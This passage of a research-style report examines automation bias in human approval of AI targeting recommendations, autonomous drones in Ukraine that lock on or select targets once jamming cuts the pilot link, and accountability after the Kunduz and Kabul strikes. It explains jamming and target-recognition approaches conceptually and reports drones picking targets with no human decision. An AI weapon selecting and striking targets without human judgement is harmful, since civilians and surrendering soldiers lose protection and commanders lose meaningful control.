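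These rates look far higher than those from West Point, but the two studies counted different things. Holbrook and colleagues looked only at rounds in which the robot contradicted the participant. Kahn and colleagues included every easier round in which the AI was wrong, even if the participant had already made the same mistake. The cadets could also check the advice against a picture, while the drone participants had only a fading memory of what they had seen.

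Participants were less likely to change their minds after first identifying civilians than after first identifying enemies. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may resist bad advice to kill more than bad advice to hold fire.

### Studies closer to military work

*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied 62 US military cadets who worked in a realistic command-and-control simulation for three months. Each cadet had an assistant for tasks such as validating targets, which was a robot for 41 of them and a human for the other 21. Each cadet then faced an imaginary war dilemma with five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians.

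The adviser first recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. About half of the cadets changed their choice (20 of the 41 advised by a robot and 10 of the 21 advised by a human). When the adviser then recommended protecting the civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again. The dilemma had no correct answer, so the experiment did not test whether cadets catch errors. But it suggests some of what looks like automation bias is ordinary openness to a familiar adviser's recommendation.

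An experiment on approving strikes, by contrast, found no automation bias. In an account published by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, the researchers report that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision-support system. The gap was especially clear when the expected collateral damage was high, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers warned against relying too much on a single study.

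*Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, made the software itself more realistic by using a close replica of a decision-support system for military targeting. A study abstract in *AI for Military Support* (2026), a post on the security blog Schneier on Security, reports that trust in military AI varied with people's predispositions, the stakes they perceived and the information on the screen. These accounts and Carnegie's may describe overlapping research, so they should not count as separate confirmations.

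Evidence on experienced soldiers is still scarce. Kahn and colleagues describe their results, which come from students, as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. They call for similar tests with sergeants, members of other branches and officers further into their careers.

### What changes the number of errors people catch

More time helps people catch errors only if they have something to check. In the nine-country experiment, participants relied slightly more on advice in the harder rounds, but those rounds both gave them less time and hid the aircraft more heavily, so the effect of time alone is unclear. Holbrook's participants could think about the final image for as long as they liked and still deferred to the robot. More time alone might therefore have improved the reported twenty-second check in Gaza very little.

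The extra time is more useful when the person has information that doesn't come from the machine. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a judgement that a person forms separately from the machine from one formed through it. A radiologist who reads a scan and the patient's history has her own evidence for disagreeing with the software, which an officer who sees only the software's output lacks. The concern about over-reliance on Maven, the American targeting software, in the Minab strike is partly about whether people had such independent evidence.

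A machine's good record can make people less watchful. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Patriot crews' confidence after the 1991 Gulf War may be an example. In the table of invented rates, a complacent approver lets through 14 wrong targets from a machine that is wrong 2 per cent of the time, while a vigilant approver lets through 10 from a machine that is wrong 10 per cent of the time. Better software reduces wrong strikes only if d, the share of errors the approver catches, does not fall too far.

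A heavy workload probably lowers d as well. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), case-by-case approval is the strongest form of control but turns into rubber-stamping when there are too many cases. The main experiments provide little evidence on this, because each participant made only 10 or 12 decisions.

Participants in the aircraft and drone experiments could also reject a target without having to explain why to a commander. War on the Rocks (2026) argues that doctrine, command climate and the way institutions evaluate people determine whether officers treat judgement as a duty or as a delay. This is commentary rather than a measurement, but it fits what happened in Afghanistan, where officers seem to have adjusted their caution to what they expected headquarters to investigate.

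An officer who follows orders to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants may not be biased. Kahn and colleagues point out that the fault then lies with senior commanders. In the case of Lavender, they argue that early reports of checks lasting only seconds were probably wrong and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. If that is correct, training individual officers to resist automation bias would not address the cause.

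### Which remedies work

Warning people that the machine can be wrong is easy, but Holbrook's robot gave that warning and most people still deferred to it when it disagreed with them.

Another proposal is to make people think before they see the machine's answer, or to show it only on request. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) lists these measures, called cognitive forcing functions, among the ways to reduce over-reliance. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment in which the measures worked, but the task was planning healthy meals. In the drone simulation, people had to give an answer and rate their confidence before the robot gave its opinion, and most still changed their answers when it disagreed. Recording people's own answers first helps measure the machine's influence, but it doesn't give an uncertain person a reason to resist that influence.

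Explaining a machine's output can lead people to trust it when they shouldn't. In the Carnegie experiment, more detail made people as willing to approve strikes based on a machine's information as on a human's. Whether that is an improvement or a danger depends on whether the machine is right, which willingness to approve does not show. According to Kahn and colleagues, a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti found that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The more effective designs made users engage critically with the output and verify it independently.

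There is some evidence that training helps. The West Point results are consistent with a benefit, and the nine-country results suggest that people with a strong AI background use advice better. But short introductory courses might increase reliance on AI, since people with moderate knowledge relied on it most in the nine-country results. To find out whether a course works, an army would have to assign officers to it at random and then test them on both true and false targets. Both are needed because a course that merely made officers suspicious would raise f along with d.

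In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors when they later worked without it. An officer who has spent months approving one system's targets might therefore repeat its mistakes when choosing targets without it.

Adding a person may not always produce the best result. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than 100 studies, in which humans and AI together did significantly worse on average than whichever was better alone. Performance fell in decision tasks, and the losses were clearest where the AI was better than the human. Where the human was better, the combination brought gains. These findings undermine the assumption that an approver will automatically correct the software, though the combination can still do better than the human alone, and accuracy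 is not the only reason to require a person's approval.

### From the laboratory to war

The laboratory results are best at showing what can go wrong. Holbrook and colleagues showed that people who take a task seriously can still follow worthless advice when they are unsure and can't check it. This doesn't show that officers would reverse their decisions in 60 per cent of real cases, since officers have training, colleagues, several sources of intelligence and a legal duty to verify targets.

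Some differences between experiments and war probably make people better at catching errors in the experiments. The advice in the aircraft experiment was wrong about half the time, so participants had frequent reason to doubt it. If a targeting system is wrong once in 50 cases, an approver may go days without seeing an error and stop looking for one. Participants in experiments also see both possible answers, whereas War on the Rocks warns that AI-supported planning can narrow the options before a commander knows there was a choice to make.

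Habits also change over time, which a short test cannot capture. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a study of judges in Kentucky who at first adjusted their decisions to a risk-scoring tool's recommendations but gradually returned to their earlier habits. A targeting officer might also come to rely on a tool less over time, or more, depending on what the unit rewards.

The largest difference between these experiments and war may be in the feedback people get on their decisions. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* explains that studies of trust in machines typically reveal the right answer after each decision, and that participants come to trust accurate aids more than inaccurate ones. In war, the officer who approved a strike may never find out who was in the building. If the force counts everyone killed as an enemy unless someone proves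 otherwise, it will record mistaken strikes as correct.

A force could supply some of that feedback by mixing old cases with known answers into the approver's queue, with a safeguard to keep them from reaching an aircraft. It could then measure d and f under the unit's real workload and tell officers which errors they had missed. Although the test would cover only errors the force already knew about, and officers might learn to recognise the planted cases, it would provide a measurement of the approver's value, which is otherwise a guess.

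## Drones that choose the target after the link is lost: Ukraine

The approvers in those experiments always had the chance to answer, but a drone pilot in Ukraine may lose the video feed before finding a target. Since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, both armies have come to depend on small attack drones, and each jams the radio signals that connect the other's drones to their pilots. A manager at a Ukrainian electronic-warfare company says in IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* that Ukraine turned to cheap drones partly because it had much less artillery than Russia. The article cites a New York Times finding that drones cause 70 per cent of the war's deaths and injuries.

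Engineers on both sides have written software that can finish an attack after the link fails. Ukrainian officials say a person still makes the decision to strike. Two reports in the summer of 2026, one about a Ukrainian test and the other about a Russian strike that killed three civilians, describe drones that picked their own targets.

### How jamming cuts the link

An attack drone's camera sends video to the pilot, who sends back steering commands. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies, and if the noise is strong enough, the drone's receiver can't pick out the commands. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance. If the jammer and the pilot's transmitter are equally powerful, the noise at the drone is stronger than the commands by a factor of

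(distance to pilot / distance to jammer)²

Suppose the jammer stands beside the target, 11 kilometres from the pilot. When the drone is halfway there, it receives the jammer's signal and the pilot's at equal strength. One kilometre from the target, the jammer's signal is 100 times as strong as the pilot's. The link therefore tends to fail near the target, where the pilot most needs it. A drone flying at 20 metres a second takes 50 seconds to cover that last kilometre, and a truck can drive several hundred metres in that time.

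Hills and buildings can also block the signal as the drone descends, and jammers can disrupt satellite navigation. Some pilots steer through a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect but which limits the drone's range. Planners can program coordinates before launch, but this works only if the target doesn't move.

### Locking on and selecting

Autonomous terminal guidance is software that steers a drone to a target its pilot has already chosen. While the link still works, the pilot marks an object on the screen. The software stores what that part of the picture looks like, finds the object in each new frame and steers to keep it in the centre. It doesn't need to classify the object as a tank or a tractor, because the pilot has already made that judgement.

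Of the two kinds of drone, only the one that selects its own target is an autonomous weapon system. It needs different software. Engineers train a model on thousands of labelled pictures of a type of object, such as military trucks. The drone flies to an area, uses the model to search its camera picture for that type of object, and attacks one that matches closely enough. A person chooses the area and the type of object but never sees the specific object the drone hits.

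| How the drone attacks | Who picks the object | Needs a link to the pilot | Needs recognition software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot steers to impact | Pilot, from the video | Until impact | No |
| Terminal guidance | Pilot, from the video | Until lock-on | No |
| Programmed coordinates | Planner, before launch | No | No |
| Selection within an area | Software | No | Yes |

A drone with a camera, a radio and a small computer could attack in any of these ways, and switching between them may require only a change to a software setting.

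Terminal guidance is already common. Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026), which summarizes a January New York Times report, describes drones on both sides that sometimes complete the last seconds of an attack alone. The software can follow people as well as vehicles. The NZ Herald describes a demonstration by Vyriy, a Ukrainian company, in which a drone chased a man on a motorcycle until his colleagues switched off the tracking.

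The pilot's judgement can go out of date after lock-on. If the link is down and a bus pulls up beside the marked truck 10 seconds before impact, the pilot can't call off the attack, although Article 57 would require the pilot to do so if the expected harm had become excessive. But the pilot has at least looked at the target, whereas nobody has when the software selects it.

### What Ukraine and Russia say about human decision

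At a press conference at Ukraine's embassy in Britain in June 2026, Ukrainian defence ministry officials and arms industry representatives said that Ukraine prohibits the use of AI for the final step of an attack, the equivalent of pulling the trigger on a human target. *Potrjeno* (2026), a Slovenian account of the New Scientist report on the event, gives their reason, which is that operators greatly reduce the risk of hitting Ukraine's own soldiers or civilians. Ukrainian troops are often close to the drones' targets, which gives Ukraine a practical reason to enforce the rule.

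The ministry describes its newest interceptor drones in similar terms. *Ukraine Scales Up Autonomous Drones That Intercept Shaheds* (Zavadska, 2026) reports that the system automates 95 per cent of the process of intercepting Shaheds, the long-range attack drones that Russia sends against Ukraine. According to Outlook India, the ministry said that an operator selects the target and gives the order to engage, after which the interceptor can do the rest. Both statements can be true, because selecting the target may be a very small part of the process. A mistake is usually less dangerous than in an attack on soldiers, because a Shahed has no crew.

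In an interview in late July, Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently lost his post as defence minister, said that Ukraine had also tested fully autonomous drones, which select their own targets, in Russian-occupied Crimea in recent months. He said the drones attacked fuel depots and military equipment and killed no civilians, according to Antena 3's *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*, a Romanian account of a New York Times investigation.

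If the prohibition covers only attacks on people, these tests may have complied with it, though a fuel depot can have guards and workers. If it covers every decision to strike, somebody must have broken the rule or authorised an exception. It is unclear which law or order contains the prohibition, so outsiders can't tell which reading is right.

Russia has not publicly confirmed that it uses autonomous targeting. Its position in Geneva is that each state should choose its own form of human control. This is too general to compare with practice, because a commander who picks a district and lets the software choose the targets there could call that human control.

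Much of the public information about Russian systems comes from Ukraine. In 2025 a Ukrainian major general, Vladyslav Klochkov, wrote that Russia's MS001 drone could analyse a scene, decide and strike without outside commands. TechSpot adds that the drone sends back data in real time, so an operator may still have been watching. Even if the drone could attack without commands, that doesn't show that Russia used it that way.

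### The claim about ten drones near Chasiv Yar

At a press conference in London, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told New Scientist that Ukraine had already used fully autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers. His claim, published on 10 June 2026, describes a single test, which Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places near Chasiv Yar, in eastern Ukraine, in about mid-2024.

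Kokhanovskyy said the test involved ten quadcopters. According to dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians*, they flew 3 to 5 kilometres in about ten minutes and then switched to "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched for targets. Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead."

No video shows the attacks. People later flew camera drones over the area and concluded that the ten attack drones had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Kokhanovskyy treated the scene's resemblance to other places where Ukrainian drones had killed Russian soldiers as support. But the scene would have looked much the same if an ordinary piloted drone had killed them, which was a real possibility in such a heavily contested area. Pictures of the same ground taken just before the launch would have been much better evidence.

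Kokhanovskyy also said that his company had not made the drones, and he did not explain how they selected targets. *Potrjeno* reports that they carried no video cameras. If so, the software must have used some other sensor, but he may have meant that the drones did not record or transmit video.

The evidence for the test is Kokhanovskyy's account of other people's drones and an inference from bodies found later. He works in the industry and might well know about such a test, but he also sells drones. Tom's Hardware calls the interview the most compelling evidence yet that an AI alone has decided to kill people. Small Wars Journal stays closer to the evidence, saying only that the test would be the first publicly reported use of such weapons against people in combat, if anyone confirms it.

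If the test happened as he described, whether it was lawful depends partly on who was in the area. A stretch of front with no civilians left might contain only lawful targets, unless some soldiers there were surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. Those soldiers are also protected, and "everything will be dead" makes no exception for them.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a small, mass-produced fixed-wing drone, dived towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city about 14 kilometres from the front line. It hit the wall of a nearby building and exploded. Early reports gave two dead and nine injured. The death toll later rose to three: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student who had tried to run, and two men aged 41 and 48.

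On 24 August the New York Times published an investigation into the strike. Ukrainian commanders, drone specialists and forensic investigators told the newspaper that an experimental AI system had guided the drone. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists their reasons. The drones in this series of attacks had cameras but no antennas for contact with a pilot. About six flew together on 6 July, and none sent radio signals. Investigators found that the drones carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars and can run image-recognition software.

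The missing antenna is good evidence that nobody was steering the drone by radio, but it does not show that software chose the target, because the drone could have been flying to programmed coordinates. Antena 3 argues that such a drone would not need an Nvidia chip, but it might need one for navigation. Ukrainian officials said that the computer was not encrypted and held pictures of the terrain, which the drone could compare with the ground below to stay on course. This would help it reach fixed coordinates when jammers block satellite navigation.

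The computer's code is stronger evidence. Officials said the code showed which objects engineers had trained the drone to recognise and attack, including propane tanks. A drone that only followed a route would not need that ability. So far, the only public account of what the code contained comes from Ukrainian specialists. Other experts could check that account if Ukraine gave them a copy of the code.

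The reporters saw and photographed the remains of two other drones, which had not exploded, and Nvidia confirmed that the computer in the pictures was a Jetson Orin. Nvidia said it does not sell the product in Russia but that resellers make it widely available. The article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, called the computer the "best evidence" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, she said the strike would be the first documented case of a Russian drone of this kind killing civilians, if the findings hold up.

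### How much the operators had decided

News outlets that retold the investigation differ on what the operators did. Digi24's *„În câțiva ani, vom trăi ca în filmul Terminatorul* reports that they programmed the drone to hit that petrol station and that the AI chose only the exact point of impact. In Meduza's account, they sent it towards the station and the software picked the final target there. Glavcom's *Російський безпілотник зі штучним інтелектом убив трьох цивільних у Запоріжжі* reports that they launched it towards an area and that the AI chose the target itself. All three rely on the same newspaper article, so some of the differences may come from paraphrase or translation.

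The differences still affect how to classify the weapon. If the station was the target, people selected it, and the software did something close to terminal guidance. If the operators chose only a district and "propane tanks" as a type of object, the software selected the target. Meduza's version is between the two. A station may have several tanks, so the drone selected a target if the tank counts as the target, but only an aiming point if the station does.

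The operators' choice of where to send the drone mattered more to the three deaths than the software's choice of what to hit there. A petrol station is normally a civilian object, and attacking one is unlawful unless its use or location makes it a military objective. Nothing in these accounts suggests that this one was supplying troops. Local air defence officials said that Russia had aimed its test drones at petrol pumps and propane tanks as well as military recruitment centres. If people deliberately sent a drone to a civilian petrol station, the attack would have been unlawful even if a person had approved the exact tank to hit.

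The drone hit a building before it reached the tanks, so the software may still have recognised them correctly. A pilot watching the video might have steered around the building or broken off the attack after seeing people, but might also have crashed.

In *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, an article in Homeland Security Newswire, Ayeza Areej, a security researcher in Islamabad, uses the strike to introduce what she calls an accountability gap. She argues that when an AI weapon makes a mistake, it can be hard to tell whether the commander, the operator, the developer or the officials who certified it are responsible. She is mainly concerned with weapons that keep learning in combat, which she says this drone did not do. The gap is smaller in the Zaporizhzhia strike because people chose the station and trained the software to find propane tanks. Ukraine has no access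 to those people, and there is no public sign that Russia has investigated them.

However, Russia may well be reviewing how the drones perform. Colonel Serhii Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, said the Russians were looking for the technology's errors and would correct them. Drones without antennas can't report back, but Russian reconnaissance drones can film the strikes, and Ukrainians suspect that spies in the city report the damage. Residents have put up plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the recognition software.

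### The military case for autonomy under jamming

A force that loses most of its drones to jamming has strong reasons to add software. Suppose a drone costs $400 and 20 out of 100 reach their targets, so each hit costs $2,000. A computer like the one in the Molniya adds about $250 per drone. If 50 out of 100 drones then hit, the cost per hit falls to $1,300. With these invented numbers, the computer lowers the cost per hit as long as at least 33 out of 100 drones hit.

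Pilots are also among the enemy's main targets, and a drone that needs no pilot lets them stay farther from danger. Some experts even argue that armies should be required to put AI in their weapons. An artillery shell or an unguided bomb can't change course if someone walks into its path, while a drone with a camera could in principle turn aside. That argument holds if the software can recognise civilians and is programmed to stop for them. No public evidence suggests that the Molniya had such a function. A drone that searches for targets can also mistakenly fly to a similar-looking object some distance from where anyone aimed, which a shell can't do.

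Jamming justifies terminal guidance much better than it justifies target selection by software. If the link usually fails in the last kilometre, the pilot has often seen the target by then and can lock on. Software selection adds most when the link fails before the target comes into view, as on long flights or where jamming covers a wide area. For fixed targets such as fuel depots, a planner can choose the object beforehand. The hardest case is a vehicle far behind the front that may have moved since it was last seen, where the force must either let the software select a target or give up the attack. Air defence crews leave some decisions to software because they have only seconds to act, but a drone unit can usually abandon the attack and bring the drone back or let it crash in a field.

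### Checking that a human decided

In September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the commission, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She said the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a system's recommendation, and she doubted that someone supervising several systems could recognise a mistake quickly enough. According to Military Times, she said AI had cut decision times in Ukraine from hours to minutes.

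Her point applies to a pilot who confirms a lock-on. Suppose the software draws a box around a vehicle and the pilot has three seconds of broken-up video to decide whether to accept it. A record of the lock-on, like an officer's approval log, would not show whether the pilot could tell a military truck from a farmer's.

The commission opened the hearing with an example of what a person can notice. In Kirkuk, Iraq, in 2004, American squad leader Nick Ellison met two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. Software trained to find armed men in vehicles would probably have matched them to its target profile, but a drone pilot several kilometres away might not have seen the man's expression either.

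When a one-way attack drone hits a target, investigators may be unable to establish even that a person approved the strike. The explosion usually destroys the computer and any log it kept. Investigators who recover an intact drone can find out what it was able to do, but if it has both a radio and recognition software, they may not be able to tell which mode another drone of the same model was using when it hit. The Molniya was easier to interpret than most because it had no antenna. If it had carried one, Russia could have said that a pilot chose the target, and investigators might not have been able to disprove this from the wreckage.

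Joseph Chapa, a former military officer who studies military ethics, urged policymakers at the hearing to ask whether anyone can audit a system's decisions afterwards. He warned that small changes in the input to statistical AI can produce very different results, and that it is hard to reconstruct how a complex system reached a recommendation. Mysyshyn wanted tests to include realistic time pressure and to check whether operators can interrupt a system and whether investigators can trace its decisions. Auditing or tracing decisions requires someone to keep records of them.

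The pilot's ground station survives the attack and could supply some of those records. If it stored the video and the moment of lock-on, a reviewer could see whether the pilot had marked the target before the link failed. If a drone hit something and the station held no mark, either the software had selected the target or the drone had flown to programmed coordinates, and a reviewer could tell which from the flight plan. An army could easily check its own units this way. Outsiders could test Ukraine's and Russia's claims only if those countries released the recordings, which would also show the enemy where its jamming works.

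## Accountability after wrongful strikes: Kunduz and Kabul

A complete record of who chose a target doesn't settle what should happen to that person if the strike was wrong. The United States had to decide this after two attacks in Afghanistan. On 3 October 2015 an American gunship destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, killing 42 people. On 29 August 2021 an American drone killed ten civilians, seven of them children, in a Kabul courtyard. People chose the target in both cases, after more than an hour of watching in Kunduz and about eight hours in Kabul. The military disciplined 16 people over Kunduz and nobody over Kabul, and it brought no criminal charges in either case.

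### Who can answer for a strike

| Form of accountability | Who answers | What has to be shown | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal guilt | An individual | A crime and the state of mind it requires | Prison |
| Command responsibility | A commander | Subordinates' crimes that the commander knew or should have known of and failed to prevent or punish | Prison |
| Administrative discipline | A member of the force | A failure to meet military standards | Reprimand, removal from command, retraining |
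| State responsibility | The state | A breach of international law by its forces | Reparation |
| Condolence payment | The state, by choice | Harm, without any admission of fault | Money for victims |

Criminal guilt depends heavily on what the accused was thinking. Suppose an officer bombs a house and kills a family. If he knew they were civilians and meant to hit them, he acted with intent. If he suspected a family was inside and bombed it anyway without checking, he was reckless. If the possibility never occurred to him, though a careful officer would have thought of it, he was negligent.

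The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge for a conviction. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians. Negligence is not enough under either approach, but American military law punishes negligent dereliction of duty and disobedience of orders, whether or not the result is a war crime.

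If a crew was negligent but nobody below the commander had a guilty state of mind, command responsibility usually doesn't apply. A commander can be guilty of failing to stop or punish a crime only if a subordinate committed one.

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, so if a crew skips a feasible check, the state has broken the law even if no crew member committed a crime. But a reasonable mistake may not break any rule, in which case the state owes no reparation. Victims also have few ways to enforce a claim, because foreign courts generally cannot try a state for its military operations and American law excludes most claims arising from combat. Families usually depend on condolence (*ex gratia*) payments, which the state can refuse or set as low as it likes.

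### The hospital on the no-strike list

The Taliban captured Kunduz on 28 September 2015. American special forces fought their way back in with Afghan units and held the police chief's compound. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders), a medical charity, kept its trauma hospital in the city open.

Since October 2014, the hospital had been on the military's no-strike list, a database of places that forces must not attack. MSF sent the hospital's coordinates again on 29 September. At least 35 people received them before the attack, according to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016), the censored report of an inquiry led by Major General William Hickman. But the planning procedure did not require anyone to consult the list, and no specific plan covered the night of the strike.

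The AC-130U, a large aircraft with guns along one side, took off 69 minutes early in response to an urgent call, so its crew missed their usual briefing. A headquarters emailed a file showing the hospital, but the crew did not receive it and the headquarters did not confirm that they had. A communications system also failed during the flight.

The intended target was an Afghan intelligence service compound that Afghan troops planned to clear of Taliban fighters. The American ground commander couldn't see it. His air controller, who directed aircraft by radio, gave the gunship its coordinates. The gunship had moved away from the city to avoid a threat from the ground. The distance made its sensors less accurate, and the coordinates appeared to mark a field. The crew looked for a compound nearby and found the hospital about 300 metres away. The controller took 15 seconds to confirm it as the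 target.

The crew reported nine men in the compound. The controller answered that the Taliban held it, "so those 9 PAX [people] are hostile". When the gunship later moved directly overhead, a crew member entered the coordinates again and saw the correct compound. The crew now had two possible target compounds and asked for a description. The controller mentioned an outer wall, several buildings and an arched gate, and the crew decided this matched the hospital.

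The ground commander said he was defending an Afghan convoy. The convoy was still about 9 kilometres from its objective, nobody was attacking it, and the gunship's crew could see it. One crew member complained that the controller was "being very vague". At 2:07 a.m. the crew sent the target's coordinates to an operations centre, where nobody plotted them. The crew opened fire a minute later.

An MSF official telephoned an American headquarters at 2:19. By 2:25 the special operations headquarters knew that the gunship was hitting a hospital, but the order to stop did not reach the crew until 2:38, after they had fired 211 rounds.

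The inquiry found no sign of hostile acts from the hospital. Taliban fighters were among its patients, but wounded fighters who are out of action are also protected. The building was well lit and had MSF flags on its roof, but no red cross or red crescent that the crew could have recognised at night.

### Sixteen punishments and no charges

Hickman's team concluded that the ground commander and the aircrew had not complied with the law of war, including the duty to take feasible precautions. They also found that the ground commander "willfully violated" the rules of engagement. To support Afghan forces by striking a building that could contain civilians, he needed approval from the top commander in Afghanistan. He instead authorised the strike as self-defence, although he had referred in his messages to softening the target. Officers made similar allegations about the strike cell in Syria.

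The top commander, General John Campbell, appointed Hickman and decided which of his findings to accept. Campbell approved the answers to the specific questions he had asked about the strike, but rejected some of the general findings as unrelated to its immediate cause and replaced the recommendations with his own. Hickman came from outside Afghanistan, but Campbell, who approved his report, was responsible for the command under investigation.

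The 16 people included a general. According to U.S. Central Command's *CENTCOM releases investigation into airstrike on Doctors Without Borders trauma center* (2016), the measures included removal from command, letters of reprimand, counselling and retraining. The command argued that the label "war crimes" is typically reserved for intentional acts and that nobody involved had known the building was a hospital. Its *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* added that senior commanders had considered equipment failures and other mitigating factors, and that a reprimand could severely damage an officer's career.

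This explains why prosecutors would have struggled to prove a deliberate attack on a hospital, but not why no one was charged with any offence. The finding that the ground commander wilfully broke the rules of engagement was a finding of disobedience, which would have been an offence even if the gunship had hit the right compound. Senior commanders could have sent that accusation to a court martial, where he could have contested it. They chose administrative measures instead, and the published explanation does not include a reason why this finding did not call for a trial.

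*U.S. Department of Defense Releases Report of Investigation* (2016), a note in a journal of international law, mentions another possible explanation for the strike, which is that Afghan forces might have deliberately misled the Americans. A New York Times Magazine article suggested this, observing that the Afghans' description did not resemble the distinctive layout of the intelligence compound. The military inquiry did not raise the possibility.

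### The objection of Médecins Sans Frontières

In *Kunduz* (2016), MSF president Meinie Nicolai said that an attack can be a grave breach of humanitarian law even if it was unintentional, and that armed groups cannot escape responsibility simply by ruling out intent. MSF also called the punishments out of proportion to the deaths and unlikely to deter future violations. It asked why nobody faced a court martial, whether the conduct was negligent and who in the chain of command was ultimately responsible.

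The legal objection is strongest if "intent" excludes recklessness. A crew that fired after noticing that a description was vague may have been aware of a serious risk that the people below were civilians. A court would have had to decide whether the crew consciously ignored that risk or sincerely believed the controller had ruled it out. If they were only careless, the law on war crimes would support Central Command.

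MSF had also asked for an inquiry by the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, a standing body that can investigate serious violations if the states concerned agree, but MSF received no answer. The American investigators interviewed more than 65 witnesses and had access to classified records that an outside body might never have obtained, but their inquiry was not independent of the armed forces.

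The United States gave condolence payments to more than 170 people and families and approved $5.7 million to rebuild the hospital. Condolence payments can help families, but they are voluntary and give recipients no right to be heard. MSF complained that victims could not sue the American military or claim compensation for lost lives and income.

### Eight hours of watching in Kabul

In August 2021 American troops were evacuating people from Kabul airport. On 26 August a suicide bomber from Islamic State's Afghan branch, ISIS-K, killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans at the airport's gates. Intelligence reports warned of more attacks, and several mentioned a white Toyota Corolla.

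On the morning of 29 August, a white Corolla stopped at a compound that the Americans associated with ISIS-K. General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of Central Command, described what followed in a briefing (U.S. Central Command, 2021). As many as six drones were watching the compound, and the strike cell followed the car from there. The car picked up and dropped off passengers and stopped for nearly two hours at a building that contained the office of Nutrition and Education International, an American aid group. Men unloaded bags and jugs. Around the same time, the cell received intelligence that an ISIS-K leader was dropping off supplies.

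In the afternoon the men loaded the car with what the cell took to be explosives. At 4:51 p.m. the car entered a courtyard about 3 kilometres from the airport. The cell reported one man in the car and another beside it. At 4:53 a Hellfire missile hit the car.

McKenzie insisted that this was "not a rushed strike", but also said that the urgency had left no time to study the normal pattern of life around the target. Both statements can be true, because the cell followed the car for eight hours but had only two minutes to find out who was in the courtyard where the missile would explode. The long surveillance gave the cell more to interpret, and almost everything it saw seemed to confirm its initial suspicion.

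The next day, Major General Hank Taylor told reporters that a self-defence strike had successfully hit an imminent ISIS-K threat (CNN, 2021). He cited "significant secondary explosions" as evidence that the car was carrying explosives. On 1 September, General Mark Milley, the highest-ranking US military officer, called the strike "righteous". Central Command had acknowledged within about six hours of the strike that civilians might have died, and it began an investigation within a day, but leaders kept defending the choice of target.

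The New York Times then published an investigation concluding that one of the dead had worked for the aid group. On 17 September McKenzie withdrew the official account and called himself "fully responsible". He said that the strike had killed as many as ten civilians, that the car was unlikely to be connected to ISIS-K, and that a propane tank behind it was the most likely source of the fireball. He said the first compound did have links to ISIS-K, but the strike cell had followed the wrong car from it.

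### No violation and no discipline

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the case. His team interviewed 29 people under oath, 22 of them directly involved. The U.S. Department of Defense's fact sheet *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) says he found no violation of law, including the law of war. He blamed execution errors, confirmation bias (a tendency to fit new evidence to an existing belief) and breakdowns in communication.

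Said had no reason to doubt the original intelligence. He told reporters, according to Janes, that the mistake was probably in linking it to a particular house and car. He recommended ways to counter confirmation bias, share information during an operation and check for civilians before a strike. He also said video showed a child at the scene about two minutes before the launch, though he thought the image was easy to miss in real time.

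Said left discipline to the chain of command. In December 2021 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted the recommendations of two senior commanders, neither of whom proposed punishing anyone. One of them was McKenzie, who had said he was fully responsible. That statement had no consequences for him, and he helped decide whether others would be punished. The Pentagon attributed the deaths to failures of process, without finding negligence or misconduct.

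That conclusion may be right. The law judges people by the information reasonably available to them, and the threat to the airport was real. But the full report is secret, so outsiders can't check whether anyone had a practical way to examine the courtyard for longer or challenge the identification. The Pentagon offered the family condolence payments and help leaving Afghanistan. The Kabul strike also led to wider reforms, which the Pentagon began in 2022 and later reversed.

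### When the knowledge is spread across many people

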